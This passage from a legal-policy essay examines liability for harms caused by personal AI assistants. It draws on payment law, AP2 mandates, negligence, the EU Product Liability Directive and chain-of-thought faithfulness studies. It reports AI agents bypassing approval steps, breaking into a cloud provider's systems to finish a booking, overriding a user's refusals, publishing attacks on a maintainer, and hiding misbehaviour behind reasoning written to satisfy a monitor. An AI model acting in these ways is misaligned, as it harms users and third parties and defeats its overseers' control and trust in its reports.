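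For credit cards, Regulation Z limits the holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. It treats use as unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the holder received no benefit. The founder could therefore lose this protection for a purchase they never approved, if the assistant had apparent authority to make it. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a man had lent his card to a business associate and told him to spend no more than $500. The associate charged over $5,000. The cardholder had written to American Express beforehand, asking it not to let the charges exceed $1,000. An Alabama court still held that the $50 limit did not apply, because he had voluntarily let the associate use the card. If courts treated assistants the same way, a spending limit given only to the assistant would not protect the founder against the card issuer.

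Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard set rules for when a bank can reverse a payment, which is called a chargeback. The usual grounds include fraud, failure to deliver and goods that don't match their description. The course does not fit any of these well, because the seller supplied what the founder's assistant ordered. In April 2025 both networks announced services that give an AI agent a digital token in place of the card number. The token makes it easier to detect an impostor, but when the founder's real assistant has made a bad choice, it also helps the bank show that no impostor was involved. American Express's promise to cover errors by certain agents is useful because it does not require the cardholder to prove fraud.

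The test in British law is whether the customer consented to the payment, and consent can cover one payment or a series. A founder's standing permission for an assistant to buy things may therefore cover the course. Payment Expert (2026) reported in March that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British payment firms, would consider whether AI payments need new or different rules, and that consent and liability were still unresolved.

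In July 2026, the UK government's *Modernising payment services consultation* opened a wider review of payment law. According to A&O Shearman (2026), the government would keep the main consumer protections in legislation and move more technical requirements into FCA rules. If the right to a refund stays in legislation, the FCA may be unable to decide alone when a user has consented to an AI's purchase. Pinsent Masons reports that the Treasury made a "trust framework" for payments by AI agents a high priority. The consultation closed on 6 October.

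The UK government wants to create a right for payment companies to lodge a mandate with a customer's bank for a series of variable payments, which could limit the damage from unexpected purchases. The consultation presents such payments as giving consumers more control over amounts and timing. If the founder's mandate allowed $500 a month, the bank could refuse the $2,400 payment, whatever the assistant had inferred. The bank would still let through a $40 payment for a book the founder did not want.

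### What a signed mandate can prove

Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to give buyers, sellers and payment companies a common record of what a user had approved. In its original design, that record consists of mandates, which are digital documents signed with a cryptographic key so that anyone can detect a later change. When the user is present, they sign a *cart mandate* that lists the exact items and price. If they expect to be away, they sign an *intent mandate* that sets conditions, such as the type of product and the maximum price, and the assistant can then buy something that meets them.

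A signature shows that somebody with the user's key approved a particular text, but not that the user read or understood it. The signature also proves less about a purchase the further the assistant has to go beyond the text, as these invented mandates for the speaking course illustrate.

| Level | What the founder signs | What the mandate can prove | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A cart containing this course at $2,400 | The founder's key approved this course at this price | Whether the founder read the cart |
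| 2 | An instruction to find help with public speaking for up to $2,500 | The course was of the right kind and within the limit | Whether the course was a sensible way to get help |
| 3 | Permission to buy things the founder usually likes, up to $2,500 | The founder allowed predictions, and the price was within the limit | Whether the founder would have wanted this course |
| 4 | Permission to buy what would be good for the founder, even after a refusal | The founder gave the assistant power to override a refusal | Whether a better-informed founder would have wanted the course |

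A bank can easily check a price, but not what the founder usually likes, let alone what a better-informed founder would want. At level 4, a mandate can at most show that the real founder knowingly gave the assistant the power to override a refusal. A vague phrase such as "purchases that support my goals" would be poor evidence of that.

In the first AP2 specification, an intent mandate recorded the assistant's understanding of the request in ordinary language. If the founder asked for help with public speaking and the assistant wrote "buy any course, including ones you have rejected", the founder could correct it before signing. This safeguard works for interpretations the assistant makes before the founder signs, but not for those it makes later from a new email or receipt.

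Mandates can also protect the user against the seller. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* argues that a verifiable record of an agent's permissions reduces the need to rely on apparent authority. If the founder's mandate excludes speaking courses and the seller can read it, the seller can hardly claim to have had no reason to doubt the order. The founder would have a much better chance of meeting the second condition of article 8.

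A seller who sees that the user's limit is $2,500 may raise the price to $2,499. A better design would tell the seller only whether an order falls within the mandate. Busch suggests building consumer protections into the protocols, so that complying with those protections becomes largely automatic. For the course, the protocol could reject any order the user has excluded. Like a bank's payment limit, though, it would not stop an assistant from making promises by email.

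### The user and the company behind the assistant

When the seller has acted properly and the bank treats the payment as authorised, the founder's remaining claim is against the deployer. The UNCITRAL Model Law does not affect such claims. Article 7 attributes the purchase to the founder in dealings with the seller, but it does not determine whether the deployer supplied a satisfactory assistant.

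The deployer's terms of service often address this. Anthropic's terms make users responsible for all "Actions" its services take on their behalf. Other terms limit how much a user can recover. OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use capped the company's total liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. If the founder's assistant came with such a cap and cost $20 a month, the founder could recover at most $240 of the $2,400. For a sponsorship of about $31,000, the same cap would cover less than 1%.

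A term that makes the user responsible for an assistant's acts may just confirm that sellers can treat the assistant's order as the user's, which is close to what article 7 already provides. Or it may mean that the user bears the loss even when the assistant was defective, which courts have more reason to object to.

In the European Union, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's disadvantage. Companies must write such terms in plain language, and courts interpret doubtful wording in the consumer's favour. The Digital Content Directive of 2019 also requires a digital service to match its contract and perform as a consumer can reasonably expect. General terms of service cannot remove these rights. A company can depart from the normal standard only if it specifically tells the consumer about the departure and the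 consumer separately and expressly accepts it. A company that wrote only that "AI can make mistakes" would hardly have told the founder that the assistant might buy something the founder had refused.

The founder would then have to show what a reasonable consumer expects from a personal AI. An assistant that buys a course against its user's stated decision is probably defective unless the user agreed to that behaviour. A wrong prediction at level 3 is less clear, because even a good assistant will sometimes guess wrong. If the deployer advertised an assistant that "knows what you want", it could hardly defend an error rate that would be acceptable in a product sold as experimental. For a service supplied continuously, the Directive generally requires the company to prove that the service worked as promised during the period of supply.

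Even if the founder wins that argument, they may not recover the price of the course. The Directive's remedies are to have the service corrected, get a price reduction or end the contract. If the assistant costs $20 a month, a full refund of a year's subscription would be $240. The Directive leaves compensation for other losses to national law, so the founder's claim for the $2,400 would depend on the country's rules about damages and on whether its courts enforced the cap.

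American courts are generally more willing to enforce limits on liability, but they can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, which is roughly one that a party imposed unfairly and that is grossly one-sided. California's Civil Code also prevents a company from using a contract to excuse its own fraud or wilful injury. Deliberately designing an assistant to override refusals would not by itself amount to either. The company's position would be much worse if it knew that the assistant was buying unwanted courses and kept the feature for the commission on each one.

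Commissions create a problem even when nobody intends harm. Busch warns that an assistant's supplier may have reasons to steer users towards its own products or those of partners who pay it, and that users will struggle to detect this. Detection becomes harder as the level of extrapolation rises. The founder can compare prices if they asked for the cheapest course, but they have no comparable way to check the assistant's claim that a course suits their better self. Article 12 of the European Law Institute's rules would require the supplier to disclose possible conflicts of interest, and article 15 would require it to warn users about sellers it knows to be a problem.

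Many of these protections apply only to consumers. A founder who buys a sponsorship for a startup is usually acting as a business, so cannot rely on EU consumer law or, in most cases, on the European Law Institute's consumer rules. Such users depend more on the contract, but may have no more power than consumers to negotiate it.

A liability cap can also make it profitable for a deployer to let its assistant guess instead of asking first. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in a thousand loses $2,400 each year to an unwanted purchase, and that a confirmation step costing $1 per user would prevent these losses. If the deployer had to compensate users in full, it would expect to pay $2.40 per user without the step, so adding it would save money. With compensation capped at $240, the expected payment would fall to 24 cents per user, and the deployer would save money by leaving the step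 out.

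## Liability for harm to other people

A founder who disputes an unwanted purchase has contracts with the seller, the bank and the deployer. A stranger harmed by a personal AI usually has no contract with any of the people behind it, and generally cannot enforce their contracts with one another. The stranger has to rely on tort law, mostly negligence, which makes people pay for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care.

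### Alice's midnight booking

IMDA's discussion paper applies negligence law to an invented case. Alice uses a personal assistant supplied by Company Y, the deployer. She has given the assistant access to a document, hosted by cloud provider Z, that contains her name, phone number and card details. With every new task, she tells the assistant to ask her before it does anything sensitive or high-impact.

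One day she asks it to sign her up for a popular class that opens for booking at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance then, so the assistant cannot open the document, and it breaks into Z's system to get the data. Z had taken its industry's standard security measures. The break-in prolongs the outage, which costs Z money, and exposes other people's documents. Some of those people later lose money to identity thieves. The assistant wrote in its reasoning that it would normally have consulted Alice on such a high-impact act, but she was asleep and the class might fill up.

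This is extrapolation at level 2, but the assistant also broke a stated rule. The paper's working group discussed a real case with the same pattern. A coding agent had fixed a bug and needed approval from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent bypassed the approval step and released the fix.

### Duty, breach and causation

To win a negligence claim, Z must show that a defendant owed it a duty of care and fell below the required standard, and that this failure caused Z a loss that was not too remote.

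In Singapore, whether someone owes a duty of care depends on whether harm was foreseeable, whether the parties had a close enough relationship (proximity) and whether policy reasons count against a duty. The group generally agreed that carelessness by any of the parties could foreseeably harm Z. Proximity is harder to show. Alice chose Z and sent her assistant there, but Company Y's only connection with Z was that one of Y's users had stored a document with Z, and the model's developer had an even more remote connection. If Y and the developer both owed Z a duty, they might owe one to everybody whose system the assistant could reach. Some members replied that companies which control how an agent operates, and intend people to use it on a large scale, should have its potential victims in mind, but this argument supports a duty without limiting its scope.

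The kind of loss can also matter. Singapore's courts use one test of duty for every kind of damage, while English and American courts are much more reluctant to allow negligence claims for purely financial loss. Much of the loss in Alice's case is purely financial.

The group suggested judging breach by comparing Alice with a "reasonable non-technical user", because Y sells the assistant to the general public. She compares well with such a user. She could have watched the assistant work, but it would be little use to her if she had to stay up until midnight to supervise a booking.

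Company Y should have tested whether the assistant followed instructions and avoided illegal acts, and added safeguards if the results were poor. Y had warned Alice that the assistant might act unexpectedly. That warning may affect Alice's claims against Y, but it did not protect Z, because Z never received it. Y's weak point is that Alice's rule was only text in a prompt, which the model might not follow. Z would argue that Y should have enforced such rules outside the model.

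The group disagreed about how much to expect of the developer. Some members would expect it to guard only against general risks, since it cannot anticipate every use of its model. Others thought it had the most control and should do more. The disagreement hardly matters here, because disobeying the user and breaking the law are both very general risks. It is less clear how much training and testing would have been reasonable, and there is no settled benchmark.

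Causation also favors Alice. Even if her rule was badly worded, a better one would probably have made no difference, because the assistant identified the act as one that required her approval and went ahead anyway. That inference relies on the assistant's written reasoning, which may not accurately describe how the model came to act.

Z can probably show that the assistant caused its loss, but it also has to connect the loss to a particular failure by a particular company. To show that more training would have prevented the break-in, Z would need access to the developer's data and experts to interpret it, and even the experts could not say how many examples would have been enough. Some members thought it nearly impossible for a claimant to pinpoint what had gone wrong. Others pointed out that courts already handle difficult technical evidence and divide fault among several parties.

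### Foreseeing a harm without foreseeing how it happens

A loss is too remote if nobody could reasonably have foreseen that type of loss. The defendant need not have foreseen how it would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the explosion burned him badly. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but burns were a foreseeable danger of the lamps, so he won.

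IMDA's paper gives the example of a company that uses a trading agent. The company may not foresee that the agent will steal from other users' accounts, but it can foresee financial loss, if only from bad trades. On this view, an AI's unpredictability mostly affects how harm happens, and failing to foresee that does not excuse anyone from liability.

Liability, like blame, depends heavily on how the harm is described. "Financial loss" covers both bad trades, which lose the client's money, and theft, which loses a stranger's. In Alice's case, Y could certainly foresee that a booking assistant might waste its user's money, but would say that exposing strangers' documents is a different type of harm. The group accepted that the break-in was arguably an abnormal escalation from the assistant's everyday work.

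Z needs to name a type of harm that a careful company would have foreseen. Some members argued that everyone knows agents behave unexpectedly, so anyone who builds or uses one has foreseen even unexpected harm and accepted the risk. This goes too far, because it would make every possible loss foreseeable, and the remoteness rule would exclude nothing.

That became easier soon after the paper appeared in May 2026. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the American law firm Dickinson Wright, recounts OpenAI's admission that its agents had compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI said that models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", which also describes what Alice's assistant did. Most of that activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally, so a deployer can still argue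 that its own product has better safeguards, but it can no longer plausibly argue that nobody imagined an agent breaking into another company's system to finish a task.

*Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* (Hawthorne, 2026) reports that leaders of AI companies have said even the most sophisticated safeguards may not stop agents from taking unauthorised actions, and that third parties may suffer as a result. Z could use such a statement to prove that the harm was foreseeable, but the company could also use it to deny breach, arguing that it is not careless to fail to prevent what no safeguard can prevent. Z's best reply would be that the company was careless to release the assistant with so much access.

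### When everyone took care

If that reply fails and a court finds that Alice, Y and the developer all took reasonable care, negligence law leaves the loss with Z and the people whose documents leaked. IMDA's paper treats this as an open policy question. This gap in liability resembles the responsibility gap, but a legislature can close it, because the law can hold people liable even if they don't deserve blame.

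The paper's considerations include how clearly companies disclosed the risks, whether those who benefit from the agent also carry its risks, whether relying on the agent was reasonable, and what insurance exists. These may help divide the loss among Alice, Y and the developer, but they give little reason to leave it with the people whose documents leaked. Those people received no disclosure, gained nothing from the booking and never relied on the assistant.

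### "The AI did it"

A California statute, AB 316, bars defendants from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm (Baker McKenzie 2026). It applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI, so in a Californian court it would bind the developer, Y and Alice. They could still dispute causation and foreseeability or point to somebody else's fault. The statute does not help Z if all three took care.

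British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected a similar excuse in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It wrongly told him that he could apply for the reduced fare after buying his ticket. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars.

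Dickinson Wright expect American courts to reach the same result, but Moffatt's case was simpler than Z's. Moffatt was a customer relying on information from the company's own website, so it was easy to find a duty of care, even for a purely financial loss. Air Canada was also the only plausible defendant. A personal AI acts for its user but runs on a service that the deployer controls, so a court that refuses to blame the AI still has to decide whether the user or the deployer is liable.

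### Yao's categories

Yao proposes a way to choose, based on how the harmful act relates to the user's plan. The framework has three categories:

- **Pure tool use.** A person controls each step, as with a calculator or a search engine. Ordinary law on defective products and warnings applies.
- **Collaboration.** Usually the user sets a goal and the AI chooses the means. Sometimes the AI gives advice and a person carries it out, as when lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented.
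- **Autonomous drift.** The AI changes its aims or takes new steps without checking with the user.

A harmful act counts as an agent-selected means, as the Davos sponsorship did, only if the log connects it to the user's goal. If the log shows no such connection, or if the AI pursued a new aim that it never proposed to the user, the act is drift. A court would also ask whether the act was within the AI's permissions and whether it was risky enough to require confirmation, but riskiness alone does not determine the category.

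When the agent chooses its own methods, Yao draws on the law of independent contractors. A client who tells a builder what to build, but not how, is generally not liable for the builder's careless methods, whereas an employer who controls how the work is done is liable for an employee's carelessness. A user who only states a goal resembles the client, so Yao would place liability for harmful methods on the developer or deployer, comparing them to a firm that gave the contractor dangerous tools.

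An AI that drifts can be compared to an employee who abandons the job. An employer may still be liable if a delivery driver hits someone while making a small detour for lunch, but not if the driver has taken the van away for a weekend, which the law calls a "frolic". Yao would likewise free the user from all liability when the AI drifts, and make the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

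In both of these areas of law, the injured person can still sue the builder or the driver. Nobody can sue an AI, and neither doctrine makes its maker liable in its place, so Yao has to rely on product law to hold the maker liable. Even there, the test in the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement on products, which Yao cites, is close to asking whether the designer took care. Under that test, a design is generally defective only if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

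Dickinson Wright rejects the frolic excuse altogether, arguing that a program is legally only its user's instrument. The firm is writing for businesses that run agents, and applying its argument to Alice would be harsh. But even on this view, she would not automatically have to pay. A driver is usually not negligent if the brakes fail without warning, even though the car is only a tool.

Under Yao's test, the break-in at Z counts as an agent-selected means because the assistant broke into Z's system to get the card details the class required. Alice would probably escape liability, but Z would have to show that Y or the developer had failed to constrain the assistant. If the break-in had served no purpose of Alice's, Z could have used the stricter rule for drift, even though the harm to Z would have been the same. Which rule applies could also depend on the assistant's written reasoning, so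 a model that produces a tidy justification for everything it does would give its developer a better defence.

### The attack on a software maintainer

Yao tests the framework on a real case from February 2026. A maintainer of a volunteer software project, one of the people who decide which changes it accepts, reported that an AI agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly given it wide freedom to find bugs, propose fixes, respond to activity on the code-sharing site GitHub and write a blog. The operator gave it few instructions and did not review the post before it appeared.

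Yao divides the incident into stages. It began as collaboration, with the operator setting a lawful goal and leaving the means to the agent. It moved towards drift when the agent turned a rejection into an attack that neither the operator's instructions nor any checked facts supported. Publication then raises the question of why the system let the agent post something so consequential without confirmation.

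The middle stage could easily have the opposite result. If the log showed that the agent wrote the post to pressure the maintainer into accepting its code, the attack would be linked to the operator's goal. By Yao's own test, it would then be a means to that goal and not drift. A person who publishes a smear to get a proposal accepted has chosen a bad method but still has the same goal.

According to Yao, the operator's liability depends on how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs. The developer or deployer may be primarily liable if the system allowed the agent to publish damaging claims without review. This is hard to apply to OpenClaw, the kind of software the agent reportedly ran on, because people install it on their own machines. There may be no company running the assistant as a service, so the operator does much of a deployer's job. An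 operator who connects a model to a public blog and lets it post without reading the posts first has made a choice that Alice never made, and it is fair to expect more care from them.

The maintainer would also have to show that the post was unlawful. Defamation law generally covers false statements of fact, so he might have no claim over a cruel post that contained only opinions and accurate facts, whoever was responsible for it.

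### Harm from an act based on a modelled ideal

Alice and the operator had both set a goal, but at level 4 there may not be one. Suppose the founder's assistant has read years of messages about a caterer who once overcharged the founder. It concludes that the founder, who avoids confrontation, would on reflection want to warn others, so it posts a review falsely accusing the caterer of fraud.

Under Yao's test, the review counts as drift because the log contains no stated goal, so the founder is not liable and the developer is strictly liable. The designer would object, as with the declined trip, that the assistant was only serving the founder. If the founder had once typed "help me live up to my values", the log would even contain a goal and a chain from it to the review. Almost any act can serve a goal that broad, so one sentence typed during set-up could turn nearly every later act from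 drift into collaboration.

A better criterion from Yao's test is whether the AI asked the user about the new aim. The founder agreed to get help living by certain values, but nobody asked them about exposing the caterer. By that criterion, the review is still drift, whatever the founder typed at the start.

The comparison with employees, however, supports holding the founder liable. Under section 7.07 of the Restatement of Agency, an employee's act falls outside the job only if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. A loyal employee who posted the false review to help the founder might well be acting within the job, and the founder would have to pay. An AI that acts for the founder's better self resembles this employee much more than it resembles a driver who takes the van away for the weekend.

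At level 4, the designer fits the role of employer better than the founder does. Employers are liable for their employees' wrongs partly because they choose, train and supervise them and profit from their work, and the designer does most of this. Treating the founder as the employer would make them liable for an act they had almost no part in. The caterer has no reason to care whose ideals the assistant was following, because the review was false even if the founder would, on reflection, have approved of it.

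### Strict liability in the European Union

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, imposes strict liability for defective products. An injured person must prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

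The Directive settles several points that matter for AI:

- **Software.** Software counts as a product, whether a company sells it on a device or supplies it online. There is an exception for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.
- **Continued learning.** Courts must consider how a product's ability to learn after release affects its safety. The recitals, which explain the Directive's purpose, add that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it does.
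- **Proof.** A court must presume a defect if the company withholds evidence it was ordered to disclose, if the product breaks relevant safety rules, or if the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that a defect or causal link is likely can also benefit from a presumption. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.
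- **Several companies.** The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product. A claimant could therefore sue both the deployer and the developer, and recover the full amount from either.

This spares Z much of the difficulty of a negligence claim. An assistant that breaks into a company's system to book a class is not as safe as people are entitled to expect. The rule on learning also resolves Matthias's worry about machines whose makers cannot predict what they will do, at least for compensation.

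The Directive covers only some kinds of loss. It covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes at all. It doesn't list purely financial loss, and according to the recitals, neither such a loss nor an invasion of privacy is enough to trigger liability. Only natural persons can claim.

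Z is a company, so it recovers nothing under the Directive. The people whose documents leaked lost money and privacy, but the assistant did not destroy or corrupt their data, so they recover nothing either unless the distress made them ill. The Directive also does not cover the Davos sponsorship, and probably does not cover the attack on the maintainer. It would cover a neighbour if an assistant wiped their family photographs from a shared folder, or a relative if an assistant injured them by ordering the wrong medicine. A personal AI that mostly writes, books and pays will more often cause losses that the Directive leaves to national law, where the victim usually has to prove fault. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

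Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. They generally cannot make its rules stricter or more lenient, but some differences will remain, because national law determines how courts calculate compensation and whether it includes pain and suffering. States can also, within limits, remove the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence looks weak for language models, because their makers know that the models sometimes behave unexpectedly. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, though a software update that substantially changes an assistant can bring it under the new ones.

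### The proposed American law on hacking by agents

Alice's case involves a break-in, but American hacking law fits it badly. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentional access without authorisation and lets victims sue if they lose at least $5,000, but neither Alice nor anyone at Company Y intended the assistant to break in. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports a federal appeals court's view that an AI agent cannot violate hacking law, though the person behind it might.

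On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act to change this. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes two main rules. Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to provide reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop violations of either rule. The bill had not passed when Dickinson Wright wrote about it on 9 November.

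The rule for operators does not make clear whose recklessness counts. An AI cannot be reckless in the usual legal sense, which involves a person knowingly taking an unjustified risk. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes Hawley's earlier account, in which users would be liable for deploying agents "in a reckless way". Under that reading, Alice would not be liable, because she told her assistant to ask first. She might be liable if knowingly running the agent were enough.

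Hawley has argued that AI companies should face the same liability as other manufacturers, and Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, describes him as pushing for strict developer liability. But as MeriTalk describes the bill, liability would not be strict, because a developer that provided reasonable safeguards would not be liable. Z would therefore face the same argument about reasonable care as in negligence. The bill also covers only hacking, so it would not help the maintainer or the caterer.

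An earlier proposal, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, comes closer to strict liability. The text published by the Senate Judiciary Committee classifies AI systems as products and allows claims against both developers and deployers. According to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, developers could be liable for defective or unreasonably dangerous products regardless of how much care they took.

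Many of Hawley's Republican colleagues and the White House prefer voluntary commitments. In October, a panel of lawyers and policy experts also warned against presuming that a developer has criminal intent because its agent did something unlawful (Keith 2026, *Panel*). That is a good objection to criminal penalties without fault, but a much weaker one to making a company pay compensation.

### Arguments for and against strict liability

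IMDA's working group was divided on strict liability. Supporters wanted to spare victims the disputes over who had failed to train, test or restrict the AI. The companies could pay first and argue about their shares afterwards. Critics feared that companies would face unlimited claims, because harm from a general-purpose agent can spread widely and unpredictably. They also thought strict liability would discourage care, since it treats a company that invested in safety the same as one that did not.

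The argument about care is the weakest of these. Even if a company has to pay for all the harm it causes, it pays less by being careful, because it causes less harm. Suppose that an assistant's break-ins cost outsiders $10 million a year, and that better testing, costing $4 million a year, would reduce this to $2 million. Suppose also that a court would consider it careless to skip the tests. The table uses these invented figures to show what the company would pay in each case, including the cost of testing.

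| | Negligence, fault always proved | Negligence, fault proved for a quarter of the losses | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without testing | $10 million | $2.5 million | $10 million |
| With testing | $4 million | $4 million | $6 million |

Strict liability gives the company a good reason to test, and so does negligence if victims can always prove fault. But if they can prove it for only a quarter of the losses, the company saves money by skipping the tests. The difficulty of tracing a failure through training data and system design can therefore remove the incentive that negligence law is meant to provide. Strict liability also makes the company pay for the $2 million of harm that remains after testing, which strangers would bear under negligence, so the company will think harder about which tasks are worth giving to an agent.

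The fear that users will become careless is more serious, but addressing it does not require making strangers bear the loss. A deployer could compensate Z and then recover part of the money from a user who had switched off its safeguards. Alice would owe nothing, while the operator of the blogging agent might owe a lot.

The strongest objection to strict liability is that claims could be unlimited. One break-in could expose the documents of thousands of people, and a small company could not insure against that at a reasonable price. The group considered capping the amount, restricting strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer products, and covering only victims within one or two steps of the agent's act. A one-step limit would be awkward in Alice's case because it might protect Z, a business that can buy insurance, but not the people whose documents Z was storing.

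A cap combined with compulsory insurance would avoid that result. The October panel discussed the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on insurance for nuclear accidents, as a model for catastrophic harm. Insurers would also have a reason to charge more to insure an assistant that can reach other people's systems without asking. But they would need to know how often such assistants go wrong, and the companies that sell the assistants hold most of that information.

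## What designers can be asked to explain and record

Users, like insurers, need information that the companies hold. When the organisers ask the founder why their speaker has withdrawn, the founder can't answer, because the assistant declined the trip overnight. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that friends and relatives ask similar questions, such as why someone turned down a job offer, without meaning to blame anyone. They think people should want to be able to answer, because answering helps them reflect on what they do and take part in relationships.

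The assistant will readily write a paragraph of reasons in the founder's place. The designer's staff have probably never heard of the trip, but they know how they built the assistant.

### Whether the AI's stated reasons are the real ones

Many language models write out a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. The assistant might write that the founder once messaged a sister about how exhausting January conferences are, and conclude that the founder would be happier at home. A founder who remembered the message would find this convincing. But the model might have declined the invitation mainly because it resembled junk mail, and the message might have made no difference.

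In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a chain of thought explains an answer only if the steps influenced it and the text leaves out nothing important. Researchers often test this by giving a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint. When the hint changes the answer, they check whether the written reasoning mentions it. In 2025 results that Barez and colleagues cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another example, a model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. It wrote out a derivation ending in 4, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint.

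In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the hint test with 498 questions on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged it 39.7% to 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. The average was 53.9% for hints that exploited a model's tendency to agree with its user, which matters for an assistant that adapts to one person. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, though a short answer also has less room for it. Either way, a deployer that keeps only the final answer loses the better evidence of what influenced it.

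These percentages are rough. Young notes that three ways of classifying the same responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), the influence of written reasoning on the answer varies with the difficulty of the task, and Barez and colleagues discuss evidence that models need their written steps for some hard problems. On other problems, the steps may not contribute to the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which models kept reasoning long after settling on an answer. A model can decline an invitation in a short email without written steps, so its stated reasons for declining probably deserve less trust than its plan for a long negotiation.

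The best counter-evidence comes from a task close to a personal AI's. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people, such as a Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each person had randomly generated preferences about five features, such as ceiling height, and the model saw only examples of their choices. When the researchers asked the model how heavily it was weighing each feature, its answers correlated at 0.54 with the weights inferred from its choices. Further training on accurate reports raised this to 0.74. The original model's answers correlated at only 0.10, so common sense about such choices does not explain the result. An assistant could therefore learn to report fairly accurately which priorities it attributes to its user, but a correlation of 0.74 leaves room for serious mistakes about any one decision.

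A designer can also test an explanation by rerunning the same model on the same data without the message to the sister. If the assistant now accepts the trip, the message affected the decision. If it still declines, the message wasn't necessary, though it may have been one of several reasons that were each enough on their own. Barez and colleagues describe the same difficulty with deleting steps from a chain of thought, because a model can often reach an answer in more than one way. The designer can run this test only if they have kept the data and the exact version of the model.

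Training an assistant to give explanations that users like could make its explanations less reliable, because the training rewards appealing explanations whether or not they are accurate. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment that rewarded models for reasoning that satisfied a monitor. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to misbehave.

### Answers that only people can give

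People also invent reasons for their actions. *Find the Gap* (Vallor and Vierkant, 2024) reviews evidence that people often do not know why they acted and give explanations that omit important causes. Barez and colleagues nonetheless see three differences between an AI's doubtful explanation and a human assistant's. In critical fields, others can check a person's account against documents and other evidence. Training can teach a model to hide its aims. Researchers may also examine a model's internal workings in ways they may not examine a person's mind.

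A human assistant who can't explain an action can still answer for it. Vallor and Vierkant point out that someone who hits another person without thinking still owes them an answer, even with no reason to give. The answer may be an apology, a remedy or a change in behaviour. People can also owe answers for what others did. If a passing driver damages a borrowed car, the borrower should explain what happened and help the owner report it. Similarly, the deployer's staff could apologise to the founder, ask the organisers to restore the slot and change the setting, even if they never discovered why the assistant declined.

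*Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (Coeckelbergh, 2019) likewise argues that the people who develop and use AI owe reasons to those it affects, and that technical tools for explaining a system's output should help them give those reasons. Developers and users should find out what the person asking wants to know, and need not describe every cause. The founder may want to know which messages the assistant relied on, while the organisers mainly need to know whether the withdrawal is final and who authorised it. On this account, the founder answers for the decision to delegate, and the designer answers for a system that could give up the slot it was told to get.

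Vallor and Vierkant describe a further obstacle, the *vulnerability gap*. They compare a doctor who misses a diagnosis with an automated system that makes the same mistake while occasionally supervised by a professional who never meets patients. The doctor may be unable to say what went wrong, but has to face the patient and may lose confidence, reputation or income. Nobody behind the automated system is exposed to the patient's anger in the same way, and Vallor and Vierkant think this matters more than the missing explanation. A deployer has the same problem if its only contact with users is a support worker who did not design the assistant and cannot change it. Thompson's proposal would require naming a person with authority over when the assistant may act alone, which should help. But that person would answer to thousands of users, and one user's lost speaking slot might make little impression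 on them.

### What a designer can answer for in advance

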